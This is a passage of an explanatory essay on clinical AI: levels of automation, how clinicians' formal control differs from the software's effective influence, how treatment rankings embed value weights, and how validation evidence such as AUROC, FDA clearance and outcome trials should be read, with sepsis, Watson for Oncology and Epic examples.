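# Recommendation systems and automated decision-makers in medicine: human control, deliberation and accountability

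## What recommendation systems and automated decision-makers do

A recommendation system proposes a diagnosis, treatment or other action for a patient, and a clinician may accept, change or reject it. An automated decision-maker produces an output that takes effect without a clinician first approving it for that patient. Developers of clinical AI have mostly built recommendation systems, as Funer and Wiesing noted in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024). There is wide agreement that AI should support, not replace, the people who decide about individual patients. But clinicians who make the final decision can still reach it in very different ways.

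Suppose a patient has sepsis, a reaction to infection so severe that organs begin to fail. The patient's blood pressure is dropping, and the nurse wants to know what to give over the next hour. The physician can order intravenous fluid, a vasopressor (a drug that tightens the blood vessels), or both. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, and excess fluid can collect in the lungs.

A physician working alone reads the chart, examines the patient and prescribes the doses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a simulation of this process, in which physicians reviewed the data of six patients and examined a mannequin before a bedside nurse asked them for a prescription.

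A recommendation system shows a physician treatment advice on a screen. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested such a system with 228 critical care physicians. The software ranks twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor by estimated risk of death.

Software that acts would choose the doses itself and change the rate on the infusion pumps. This is hypothetical for sepsis, but other parts of medicine have come closer. UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2025, gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin-dose instructions within targets and limits that clinicians set, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. A pilot in Utah lets software renew some prescriptions.

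### The steps of clinical deliberation

Clinical reasoning is roughly the process by which clinicians combine medical knowledge with information about a patient to reach a diagnosis and a treatment plan. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, objects that the term covers many things, since clinicians in each of about 183 specialties reason a little differently. Researchers also have no agreed standard for measuring it. Any list of steps is therefore a simplification, and clinicians loop back and skip ahead. Five steps are still enough to show what passes from clinicians to software: gathering information, forming possible answers, comparing them, choosing one, and giving reasons for the choice. The comparison also includes carrying out the choice, which comes after deliberation,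 because some software does that too.

| Step | Physician alone | With a recommendation system | With an automated decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Reads the chart, examines the patient | Software reads the chart; the physician may do so too, and examines the patient | Software reads the data that reach it |
| Form possible answers | Physician thinks of workable plans | Software supplies a set; the physician may add to it | Software works from a set fixed in advance |
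| Compare them | Physician weighs benefits and risks | Software scores the set; the physician may weigh it again | Software |
| Choose one | Physician | Physician, often with the software's choice in view | Software |
| Give reasons | Physician | Physician, who may borrow reasons shown on the screen | Software may log a rationale; people answer for the rules behind it |
| Carry it out | Physician orders, nurse administers | Physician orders, nurse administers | Software starts the action or instructs someone to |

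The word "may" is important in the column for recommendation systems because physicians can go through every step unaided before looking at the system's answer, but they don't have to. A physician with many other patients has an obvious reason to start from the answer already on display.

The software also gathers different information from the physician, because it works from recorded data. Funer and Wiesing point out that training data depict only what someone could measure and put into usable form, so the AI has no access to anything else. A physician at the bedside may notice that the patient looks worse than an hour ago, or hear from a daughter that her father would not want to go on a ventilator. If neither fact reaches the record, the software cannot take it into account, however carefully the comparing step is done.

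### Ten levels of automation

Engineers had a vocabulary for these handovers well before the present wave of clinical AI. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Their starting point was that automation changes what people do and does not merely take work off them. For decisions and actions they used a scale of ten levels, which Sheridan and William Verplank had drawn up in the 1970s:

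1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the human only if it determines that it should.
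10. It decides and acts without regard to the human.

Levels 2 to 6 matter most in medicine. At level 2, the physician sees all twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor and must compare them without help. The list is complete only within the grid that the designers chose. If the patient has heart failure that was mistaken for sepsis, the right response may involve a test or treatment that the grid does not contain.

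At level 3 the software shows perhaps three combinations. The physician may still choose any of the other nine, but has to think of them without help, and someone has had to decide where the list should stop. At level 4 the software shows only one plan. Unless the designers add more to the screen, the physician cannot tell whether the second-best plan was nearly as good or much worse.

Below level 5, a physician who agrees with the system's suggestion still has to write the order, and will probably look at the dose while writing it. At level 5, the physician's approval starts the treatment, so agreeing takes only a click, while disagreeing still means working out an alternative.

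At level 6, the software acts unless the physician vetoes the action, whereas at level 5 it needs the physician's approval. If the physician has been called to another bed and does not respond, the patient gets the drug under level 6 but nothing new under level 5. The outcomes differ even though the physician has the same formal authority to refuse, which is a good reason not to treat a right of veto as equivalent to a duty of approval. Above level 6, the software acts regardless of the physician's response, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the human learns about the action.

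The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues covers part of this range. Some physicians saw a single recommended treatment (level 4), and others saw the two or three options with the lowest predicted mortality (level 3). Another group saw one to three options to avoid. That format does not fit neatly on the scale, because the software rules out the worst plans but leaves the physician to search among all the others.

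More generally, assigning a system one number hides differences in how far each of its functions is automated. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves separated four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it), each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. The sepsis software does all of its own analysis and none of the implementation. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of human–robot collaboration, similarly recommends that reports on clinical robots separate what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without input, and who approves and overrides.

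### A clinical scale with two boundaries

The ten levels were not designed for hospitals, and they don't cover some questions that hospitals have to settle, such as whether anyone authorised a particular order for a particular patient. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale based on that question.

At A0 (informational support), the software might display the sepsis patient's blood pressure over the past six hours. At A1 (advisory decision support), it recommends more fluid. At A2 (human-confirmed execution), it prepares the order, with volume and rate filled in, and a physician releases it. At A3 (bounded delegated action), it could adjust the vasopressor within limits that clinicians have set, without needing approval for each change. A4 is adaptive autonomous management. In *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation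 comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an emergency physician employed by an AI company describes a US government request for proposals for AI that would manage heart failure independently. Such a system appears to be close to A4.

Liu and Liu classify tasks and actions within a workflow rather than whole products. This is useful because one product can operate at several levels. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, argue for deliberately building systems that act alone on cases that meet defined criteria and only support the clinician on the rest. It would be wrong to call such a system "advisory" or "autonomous" without specifying the case.

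Two boundaries divide the scale. The first is between A1 and A2, where the software starts to prepare actions that are ready to execute. At A2, Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation of the specific case before an action is released. The second is between A2 and A3, where the software may start to act without anyone authorising the case at the time.

The A1–A2 boundary matters, although crossing it transfers no authority, because a prepared order takes less effort to accept than to reject, as at level 5. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* also treats readiness for action as significant. It reserves its tier for assistive tasks, such as drafting notes or summaries, for output that is low in risk, easy to verify and "not directly action enabling".

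Case-by-case review ends at the boundary between A2 and A3. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, illustrates this with two examples of different degrees of agency: drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve, and placing an order autonomously. It adds that human oversight is most useful before a consequential or irreversible action and least useful as a nominal final check. A2 corresponds closely to level 5 on the older scale. Level 6, which gives the physician a limited time to veto an action, belongs on the A3 side because a physician's silence is hardly an explicit and informed authorisation.

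Several other schemes draw the line in about the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* runs from L0 to L5, with the shift from advice to delegated execution at L3. AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, sorts systems by whether and when a human reviews their actions: the human approves each action beforehand ("in the loop"), supervises and steps in if needed ("on the loop"), or does not review at all ("out of the loop"). Clinicians seem to find the distinction natural. In the interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses distinguished consulting a tool from delegating part of their workflow to it, although their briefing had not explicitly done so.

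People can agree on where to draw a line and still apply it inconsistently. Liu and Liu's viewpoint does not test their scale, and they list agreement between classifiers among the matters that still need independent evaluation.

### Formal control and effective influence

Both scales mainly measure formal control, the recognised authority to accept or reject what a system proposes. Effective influence is how far the system's output changes which options people consider and which one they choose, regardless of who formally decides. The two often coincide, but not always.

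*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) centres on the distinction between decision support and "effective decision influence". Decision support software organises information, estimates risk or presents options, but leaves the clinician's independent assessment and the available choices substantially unchanged. Software has effective decision influence once its output materially shapes which options people consider, how those options rank, who counts as eligible for an operation, or which course people prefer. A nominally advisory system can reach that point because clinicians routinely defer to it, its score determines access to treatment, or the institution makes it awkward to deviate from its output.

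Leivaditis and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a high risk of death after a heart transplant. That probability alone doesn't determine whether to transplant. Before deciding against it, someone has to compare the risk with what happens if the patient gets no transplant, consider the alternatives, and ask what the patient wants. They worry that "high risk" will turn into "not a candidate" without anyone taking those steps. The surgeons would still have full formal control, but in practice the decision would rest on the score alone.

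A strict reading of the distinction would leave very little software in the category of mere support, because almost any ranked list changes which options come to mind. The distinction therefore depends on the word "materially", for which the review gives no threshold. One way to measure this is to compare the choices of clinicians who see the output with those of clinicians who do not. In the sepsis experiment, physicians deciding without AI picked the plan that the software would have recommended in 8.0% of decisions, while physicians who saw the recommendation picked it in 26.8%. The rate more than tripled although both groups had the same formal control. They were free to choose anything on the grid, and most of those who saw the recommendation chose something else.

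Counting how often clinicians accept a system's advice probably understates its influence. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing theories of AI-assisted decisions for concentrating on how much people should rely on advice, when information from AI can enter their reasoning at several points. One physician in the sepsis experiment reported spending more time thinking about the patient because the advice felt like someone watching and judging. The advice therefore affected this physician's deliberation, whether or not the physician followed it.

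Recommendations are useful only if they sometimes change decisions, so their influence is not bad in itself. Funer and Wiesing ask what a physician's freedom to decide is for. Patients may refuse treatment for poor reasons or none, since the life in question is their own, but physicians have no such right to be arbitrary. Society grants physicians discretion because general rules cannot cover every individual, and discretion lets them serve the patient better. Funer and Wiesing conclude that if software demonstrably serves a given patient better than the physician's own discretion, the physician may not simply ignore it, but may depart from its recommendation when there are arguments that it is wrong for the case.

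By the same argument, a physician who has the power to reject a recommendation but no means of judging it has little more than formal control. A patient's consent requires adequate information and an understanding of it, as well as the absence of force. Funer and Wiesing hold that physicians' autonomy has comparable conditions. Physicians must be able to assess the patient's situation, follow the best available evidence and, where the patient is competent, share the decision.

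Clinicians can also have considerable influence over decisions they do not individually approve. With a system like UpDoc, they do not approve each insulin dose, but the targets and limits they set beforehand constrain every dose the software can advise.

### A continuous scale and a legal break

Software can have increasing influence on a medical decision, from displaying a chart to ranking options to preparing an order for a clinician to sign. In the United States, an important regulatory distinction depends on the clinician's role in the process. Under FDA guidance on clinical decision support, updated in January 2026, software that lets a physician independently review the basis of a recommendation can now fall outside the agency's regulation of medical devices. The emergency physician writing in the Los Angeles Times gives the example of a drug interaction warning that appears before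 the doctor signs. The exemption covers only AI with a doctor in the loop. The physician's employer has an interest in how the rule develops, but Leivaditis and colleagues similarly describe the guidance as saying that professionals should be able to check the basis of a recommendation and not rely primarily on the software.

To qualify for the exemption, software must therefore advise a clinician and let the clinician review the basis for its advice. Software that acts without a clinician approving the case cannot qualify.

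Professional bodies have begun to treat AI's role in medicine as a matter of degree. In its non-binding framework of October 2026, the American Medical Association asks health care providers to define what an AI system may do, under what conditions and with what oversight. Kallur summarises the framework in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*.

A rule based on the clinician's role tracks formal control more closely than effective influence. A transplant score that surgeons almost never contradict could be lightly regulated if it met the FDA's conditions, while software that makes only small insulin adjustments is regulated more strictly. Leivaditis and colleagues would govern the transplant score according to its actual influence. Their proposal is hard to apply before a product goes on sale. A regulator can check the design for an approval step at that stage,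 but cannot yet observe the software's influence, which depends on how each hospital's staff use it.

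## How options are selected and ranked

Before a physician sees a ranked list of treatments, the people who built the software have chosen which treatments it can propose, which outcome it predicts for each one, and what counts as a good result. They may have written rules that exclude some treatments. They have also decided how to order the rest, how many to show, and whether one is preselected. Any of these choices can change what the physician prescribes.

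### From past patients to a ranked list

The sepsis software that Sivaraman and colleagues tested builds its list from twelve treatment plans, each for the next four hours. Each plan combines one of four fluid options (none, up to one litre, more than one litre, or a diuretic, which makes the body shed fluid) with one of three vasopressor options (none, one, or more than one).

The software estimates how a patient would fare under each plan from what happened to similar patients in the past, so it needs a measure of similarity. To get one, the developers divided the records of 21,065 patients with probable sepsis into four-hour periods. The records cover demographic details, existing illnesses, bedside observations, drugs, and earlier decisions about fluid and vasopressors. The developers corrupted parts of these data and trained a neural network to restore the originals, without labelling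 any treatment as good or bad. To restore the data, the network has to encode which features of a patient tend to go together, and it does this by condensing each period into a list of numbers. If two periods have similar numbers, the patients were probably in a similar condition.

For a new patient, the software retrieves the 100 most similar periods, or "nearest neighbours". It groups them by treatment, calculates the in-hospital death rate for each group, and ranks the treatment with the lowest rate first.

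Suppose 20 of the neighbours received up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, and 3 of them died (15%). Another 10 received the same fluid plus one vasopressor, and 2 of them died (20%). The software would rank fluid alone higher. If one more vasopressor patient had lived, that group's death rate would have been 10% and the software would have ranked fluid plus vasopressor higher. The method does produce groups this small, because a hundred neighbours spread over twelve plans average about eight per plan. In a group of eight, a single death changes the estimated death rate by 12.5 percentage points.

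Differences in how sick patients are can also distort the comparison. Doctors give several vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is collapsing, and many of those patients die regardless of treatment. If the software compared them with all other patients, vasopressors would look deadly. Comparing only similar patients should prevent this, but only for differences that the records capture. A doctor may have held back a vasopressor because the patient looked healthier than the measurements suggested. If nobody recorded that, the plan without a vasopressor will look more effective than it is, because the patient was going to do well anyway.

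Scridon, Halațiu and Cozac (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, review software for choosing drugs against atrial fibrillation, a common disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly. They distinguish prognostic models, which estimate what will happen to a patient under the care the patient actually gets, from comparative causal models, which estimate how the same patient would do on each of several drugs. Only a comparative model could guide the choice between drugs, and they report that validated evidence for this use is lacking. The sepsis software is meant to make this kind of comparison using death rates from ordinary care, so its results depend on how well it matches the patients.

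### Treatments that never reach the list

In the sepsis experiment, physicians had 14 to 16 options for each case, but the software ranked only twelve. The others were conditional plans, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor if the patient did not respond. Waiting to see how a patient responds is ordinary medicine, but the software could never recommend such a plan, probably because it works from what patients received. A chart that shows fluid followed by a vasopressor does not show whether the doctor had planned it that way.

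The method also cannot calculate a death rate for a plan that none of the 100 neighbours received, so it can only favour one existing practice over another.

Some lists rank treatments on the assumption that the patient should have one of them. One example is software that ranks six drugs for atrial fibrillation. Scridon and colleagues would first ask whether to prescribe such a drug at all, and later whether to stop it or use catheter ablation, in which a cardiologist destroys small areas of heart tissue that sustain the irregular rhythm.

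In intensive care, the earlier decision is often whether to aim for recovery or comfort. Clark, Wragg and colleagues interviewed seven intensive care clinicians at a Bristol hospital for *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024). One nurse said that the team has to establish "a direction of travel" because full treatment and palliative care are "two very different platters of options". The sepsis grid lists options for full treatment. It includes giving neither fluid nor a vasopressor, but it has no option for keeping a dying patient comfortable.

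Software can report that a patient falls outside its range. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments, gave no recommendation for types of case it did not support and listed the reason as "out of scope", according to *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology and clinical practice*, a study at a Chinese lung cancer centre. This message doesn't help a patient whose type of case is supported but whose best treatment is not among the options the software can recommend.

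### What the score counts

The sepsis software ranks treatment plans by deaths in hospital. It counts a patient who goes home needing dialysis for life the same as one who recovers fully, and it counts a patient who dies a week after discharge as a survivor. This objective is defensible for patients in septic shock, since survival matters to nearly everyone and deaths in hospital are easy to count.

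Choosing an objective is harder for atrial fibrillation. The simplest one, freedom from any recurrence of the irregular rhythm, would count a drug as a failure even if it reduced a patient's episodes from one a day to one a month. Scridon and colleagues point out that some patients have fewer or shorter episodes on a drug, or milder symptoms, without being free of the disorder. Others feel unwell although their episodes are rare. A drug can also fail because the patient stops taking it, perhaps because of side effects or the monitoring it requires. Scridon and colleagues therefore want researchers to assess these outcomes jointly rather than combine them into one composite outcome.

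Other systems predict what clinicians would choose, rather than what will happen to the patient. Jung, Yang and Kim (2026), in *A Hierarchical Machine Learning–Based Framework for Clinical Decision Support*, built software that recommends components for foot orthoses, the custom inserts that support a patient's feet. They trained it on 6,462 visits to one South Korean hospital clinic to predict which of fifteen components the clinicians had prescribed. It lists first the component those clinicians would most probably have chosen, and the ranking does not take into account whether the inserts relieved pain.

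A ranking learned from one group of clinicians reflects that group's habits. Oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology, which IBM then offered to hospitals around the world. *Ethics of medical AI*, by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, discusses an early study from Thailand that compared Watson's advice with that of local oncologists. They differed partly because the Thai oncologists preferred non-US guidelines for certain cancers, especially gastric cancer. The systematic review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* covered 26 studies of Watson and found that its agreement with hospitals' cancer teams was generally lower where patients had limited access to the recommended therapies.

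### A worked ranking

Most treatments do good and harm at once, so software that puts them in a single order needs some rate of exchange between the two. Take three invented treatments for the same disease. Treatment A gives a 90% chance of survival and a 40% risk of serious side effects. For B the figures are 86% and 10%, and for C they are 80% and 2%. Let the software compute

score = survival − w × side-effect risk

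The weight w is the number of percentage points of survival worth giving up to avoid one percentage point of side-effect risk. At w = 0.2, a patient would accept a loss of at most one point in survival for a five-point drop in side-effect risk.

| w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 86 | 80 | A, B, C |
| 0.2 | 82 | 84 | 79.6 | B, A, C |
| 0.5 | 70 | 81 | 79 | B, C, A |
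| 1 | 50 | 76 | 78 | C, B, A |

A and B tie when 90 − 40w = 86 − 10w, which gives w of about 0.13. B and C tie at w = 0.75. A therefore ranks first below 0.13, B between 0.13 and 0.75, and C above 0.75. The predictions are the same in every row, so two people who accept every figure about survival and side effects can still disagree about which treatment is best if they choose different values of w.

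Suppose the designers rank by survival alone and show only the top two options, A and then B. A patient whose own weight is 1 discusses them with the physician and sensibly chooses B, which scores 76 at that weight. C would have scored 78, but neither the patient nor the physician saw it. If the designers had used w = 0.2, the patient would have seen B first and A second. C enters the top two only when w exceeds about 0.26.

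Designers who rank by survival alone give side effects a weight of zero, though they may not think of this as choosing a weight. A company that sells A would benefit from that choice and could argue for it without disputing any of the predictions.

The formula is crude because it groups nausea with permanent nerve damage, though a patient may care far more about one than the other. A more realistic version would need a separate weight for each kind of harm, so the designers would have to make more judgements and could leave more of them unstated.

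### Exclusion rules, cut-offs and defaults

An exclusion rule removes a treatment whatever its score. If the designers ban anything with a side-effect risk above 30%, they remove A for everyone, including the patient who cares only about survival. Such rules are often sensible. Doctors choosing a drug for atrial fibrillation already rely largely on exclusion, for reasons such as structural heart disease, poor kidney function or an interaction with another medicine. Scridon and colleagues explain that doctors can identify acceptable drugs this way, but not which of them is likely to work best for the patient. Amiodarone generally keeps the heart in its normal rhythm better than dronedarone does, but it does more harm to other organs. A doctor who keeps excluding drugs until only the safest is left may therefore choose one that controls the rhythm poorly.

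Designers can also show the treatments that the software excludes. Watson marked treatments green for recommended, amber for consideration and red for not recommended. Red meant there was a specific contraindication or strong evidence against the treatment. An oncologist who thought a contraindication didn't apply could at least see what Watson had ruled out. If the software deletes the treatment instead, the oncologist has to notice that it is missing.

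The cut-off determines how far down the ranking a clinician can see. For the foot orthoses, Jung and colleagues found that the top three components covered 71.7% of everything the clinicians had prescribed, while the top eight covered 97.0%. The top three included at least one prescribed component 97.4% of the time, but an orthosis usually combines several components, so finding one of them is not enough.

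Jung and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that has the software recommend a component only when its predicted probability is high, with thresholds set to keep unnecessary suggestions rare. Under this rule, the software withheld 96.00% of the components that clinicians had not prescribed, but it recommended only 28.71% of those they had. Such a list may be useful as a source of safe suggestions, but a clinician who treated it as a complete prescription would leave out most of what the patient's own clinician had ordered.

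A system that recommends only one treatment can hide others that experts rate just as highly, even when its recommendation is right. Five sepsis experts rated every treatment option in each case used by Sivaraman and colleagues, and gave the highest score to between one and four options per patient. A physician may have good reasons to prefer a top-rated option that the system doesn't show.

Cut-offs also affect how well a system appears to perform. An early study in India reported that Watson agreed with experts in 96.4% of lung cancer cases. As Di Nucci and colleagues point out, the researchers counted a case as agreement if the experts' choice appeared anywhere in the green or amber groups. Watson's first choice may therefore have matched the experts' choice in fewer cases.

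A default is the option that takes effect if the clinician changes nothing. It is separate from the order in which options are listed. Software could list treatments A, B and C alphabetically, without ranking them, and still open with A's dose filled in, which would give A the same advantage as any pre-filled order. If the software opened with nothing selected, the clinician would have to choose a treatment. Designers who want to leave the choice open therefore have to check what the order form fills in as well as how the list is arranged.

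### Whose values set the order

In the worked example, the designers' weighting determines which treatments the patient hears about, even though the best treatment depends on the patient's weighting. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) raised this objection to Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for every patient by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. Some people want the longest remission, while others would give up some of that time to avoid months of vomiting. McDougall also feared that a ranked list would make the choice look like a calculation with one right answer, so that neither doctor nor patient would notice the value judgement in it.

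*Ethics of AI in Medicine* calls this machine paternalism, in which the values of the people who program the software displace the patient's own. It describes Watson as ranking treatments by length of life rather than quality of life. Even this description slightly overstates what the ranking measures, because a treatment can delay the return of a cancer without extending life.

McDougall argues that the patient's values should drive the ranking, so it is too late for doctor and patient to discuss them once they have the list. The two-item list supports this, because discussing A and B will not reveal C. The argument is weaker if the screen shows all three treatments with their survival and side-effect figures. The patient with w = 1 can then find C, and the objection depends on whether ranking a treatment first itself influences the choice.

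McDougall wanted to keep such software but give it a "value-flexible" design, in which the ranking responds to the individual patient's goals. In the example, the physician would find out the patient's w before ranking the treatments.

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci rejected the argument. One of his objections is that Watson is machine learning and not AI, but a fixed weight has the same effect whatever the software is called. His more serious objection is that Watson gives advice and does not make the decision. Doctors have always presented options to patients in some order, so any pressure the order creates existed long before computers. He thinks patients are entitled to take part in the decision but not in producing the medical evidence used to make it.

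Doctors also rank options, but a doctor can ask what matters to a patient before suggesting anything, and a patient who dislikes one doctor's leanings can look for another doctor. When many hospitals use the same software, a patient who moves between them gets rankings with the same leaning.

Di Nucci also thought machine learning was well placed to take patients' individual values into account, and better placed than overworked oncologists, which is close to what McDougall was asking for. McDougall (2019) replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, denying that the argument was apocalyptic and repeating that systems like Watson bring opportunities for shared decisions as well as risks.

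At the end of his paper, Di Nucci worries that including the patient's point of view in the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. The worked example suggests that no ranking is purely medical, because even ranking by survival alone gives side effects no weight, which is a value judgment. The predictions of survival and side effects can be purely medical, or nearly so. If the software shows those predictions first and applies the patient's weight as a separate step, people can inspect both. The advice becomes opaque when designers merge them into one score and display only the result.

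Di Nucci's later chapter with Jensen and Tupasela distinguishes less sharply between advice and decision. Watson supports the oncologist's task partly by doing it, since it produces its own list of recommendations. The chapter therefore describes a continuum of uses, from giving Watson very little influence to giving it full control over which treatment to recommend.

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, aim to clarify this debate and make part of it measurable. They use the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy to separate two possible effects. How Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, roughly people's ability to make up their own minds, while how it produces its knowledge might affect practical autonomy, roughly their ability to act on their decisions.

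Debrabander and Mertes propose measuring value-congruence, which is whether the treatment a person chooses fits what that person values. They took the measure from research on decision aids for patients and collected no data with it themselves. In the example, researchers would establish that a patient's weight is close to 1 and then check whether the patient ends up with C. If patients whose doctors used Watson got treatments that fitted their values as often as other patients did, McDougall's worry would be much weaker. The measure is difficult to use because researchers need to know a patient's values independently of the choice, and many people work out what they value only when they have to choose.

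In *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, Gerdes defends ranking treatments in advance, arguing that too much information can also deprive patients of autonomy. A patient with an unordered list could ask the physician which of two treatments is better, then compare that one with the next, and so on. For twelve treatments, this takes eleven comparisons, each involving several risks and benefits. A ranked list gives the patient somewhere to start, and the patient can still reorder it. Gerdes's example is XDECIDE, a cancer system in which human experts discuss the AI's ranking before a report goes to the patient and the oncologist, who can each suggest the treatment they prefer.

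Comparing treatments is a real burden, and McDougall's objection doesn't remove it. Gerdes gives a reason to put the treatments in some order, but that order need not be the designers'. Software that asked the patient a few questions before ranking the treatments would save just as many comparisons. Gerdes suggests that a ranking can reflect what a rational agent would consider in their best interest, but in the worked example, whether a rational agent picks A, B or C depends on w.

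Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish strategic delegation, in which people hand over a task because someone else will do it better, from economic delegation, in which they do so to save time or money. Relief from overload is mainly an economic reason to delegate. It may justify letting software sort twelve treatments before a busy clinic, but it doesn't give the physician grounds to think the software's order is better than one they would have reached with more time.

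### Attention to the options on display

Physicians also have limited attention. In the Bristol interviews, a resident doctor imagined a system that offered three options and left out a fourth: "now I'm just thinking about those three options". But the same doctor said that clinicians forget a lot of options, so a list can also remind them of a treatment they would have missed. The effect depends on what the doctor would have thought of without the list. Seeing three options helps a doctor who had only one plan in mind, but it may keep a doctor who was about to think of the fourth from doing so.

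One doctor raised this worry about a hypothetical system. Clark and colleagues spoke to three resident doctors and four nurses, but no senior doctors, in group sessions of about 35 minutes. The researchers did not measure how many options anyone considered with or without a list.

A nurse in the same interviews thought that clinicians would accept a recommendation more readily if the screen presented it as "options available to you" than as "you should do this". Designers might well choose the softer wording out of respect for clinicians' judgement. If the nurse is right, it would also give the software more influence over what clinicians prescribe.

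The sepsis experiment offers firmer evidence that short lists steer physicians toward the listed options. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider picked one of them more often than physicians working without AI. This does not prove that the list narrowed their attention, because a physician who picked from it may have considered the other plans and found them worse, or may never have thought of them. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to record which plans physicians considered as well as the one they ordered.

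## What it means that an option has been validated

A physician may accept the treatment at the top of a list because the software that ranked it is "validated". Validation means testing a system against reference data or patient outcomes, usually across a population. In practice, "validated" can mean that the software was accurate on test data, that it worked at the physician's hospital, that a regulator cleared it, or that patients did better when clinicians used it, and some of these can be true of a system while others are false.

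### Test data and real hospitals

Developers usually hold back some patient records from training and then check the software's predictions against them. A common measure for software that predicts whether an event such as sepsis will happen is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In the sepsis case, this is the probability that the software gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5.

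Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first sepsis prediction model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of that model on 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

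Part of the gap may come from the model's use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on those orders can score well on old records yet give the doctor little warning.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and it performed better than the first version at every site.

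Those results are good evidence that the software worked at these hospitals, but they depend on local settings. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis.

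The percentage also depends on what counts as one prediction. The software recalculates its score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues found that only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold preceded sepsis within four hours, so accurate figures from the same evaluation could be used to argue for or against the software.

The results also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of the patients with sepsis. An emergency physician there cannot assume that the 0.82 applies to a patient who already has sepsis on arrival.

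### Clearance and patient outcomes

Nearly all AI devices on the US market got there through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, point out that this pathway does not require prospective testing on people. They found that 60 of 950 cleared devices had been recalled. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, though manufacturers that test their products may also be more careful in other ways.

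Evidence about patients' health is much scarcer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of those 34 had trials with a primary outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission.

The title is somewhat overstated. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, not all of which they could open, so they may have missed trials that began after clearance. Even if they missed nine in ten outcome trials, the true number would be only 30, or about 2% of the devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that six of 691 devices had a randomised trial among their reported studies.

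Software that makes accurate predictions may not improve patients' outcomes. A correct sepsis alert may come after the doctor has started treatment, or the doctor may be ignoring alerts because most of them are false. To find out whether the software helps, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians used it with similar patients whose clinicians did not.

Even a good trial of this kind measures an average effect. Suppose that, among every 100 patients, the software saves five who would have died and leads to the deaths of two who would have lived. The trial will show three fewer deaths per hundred, which is a good reason for a hospital to adopt the software, but a physician can't use that result to determine whether the next patient is one of the two.

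### An overall accuracy of 88%

Suppose that software recommends the right treatment in 95% of routine cases and 60% of complex ones, and that 80% of cases are routine. Its overall accuracy is

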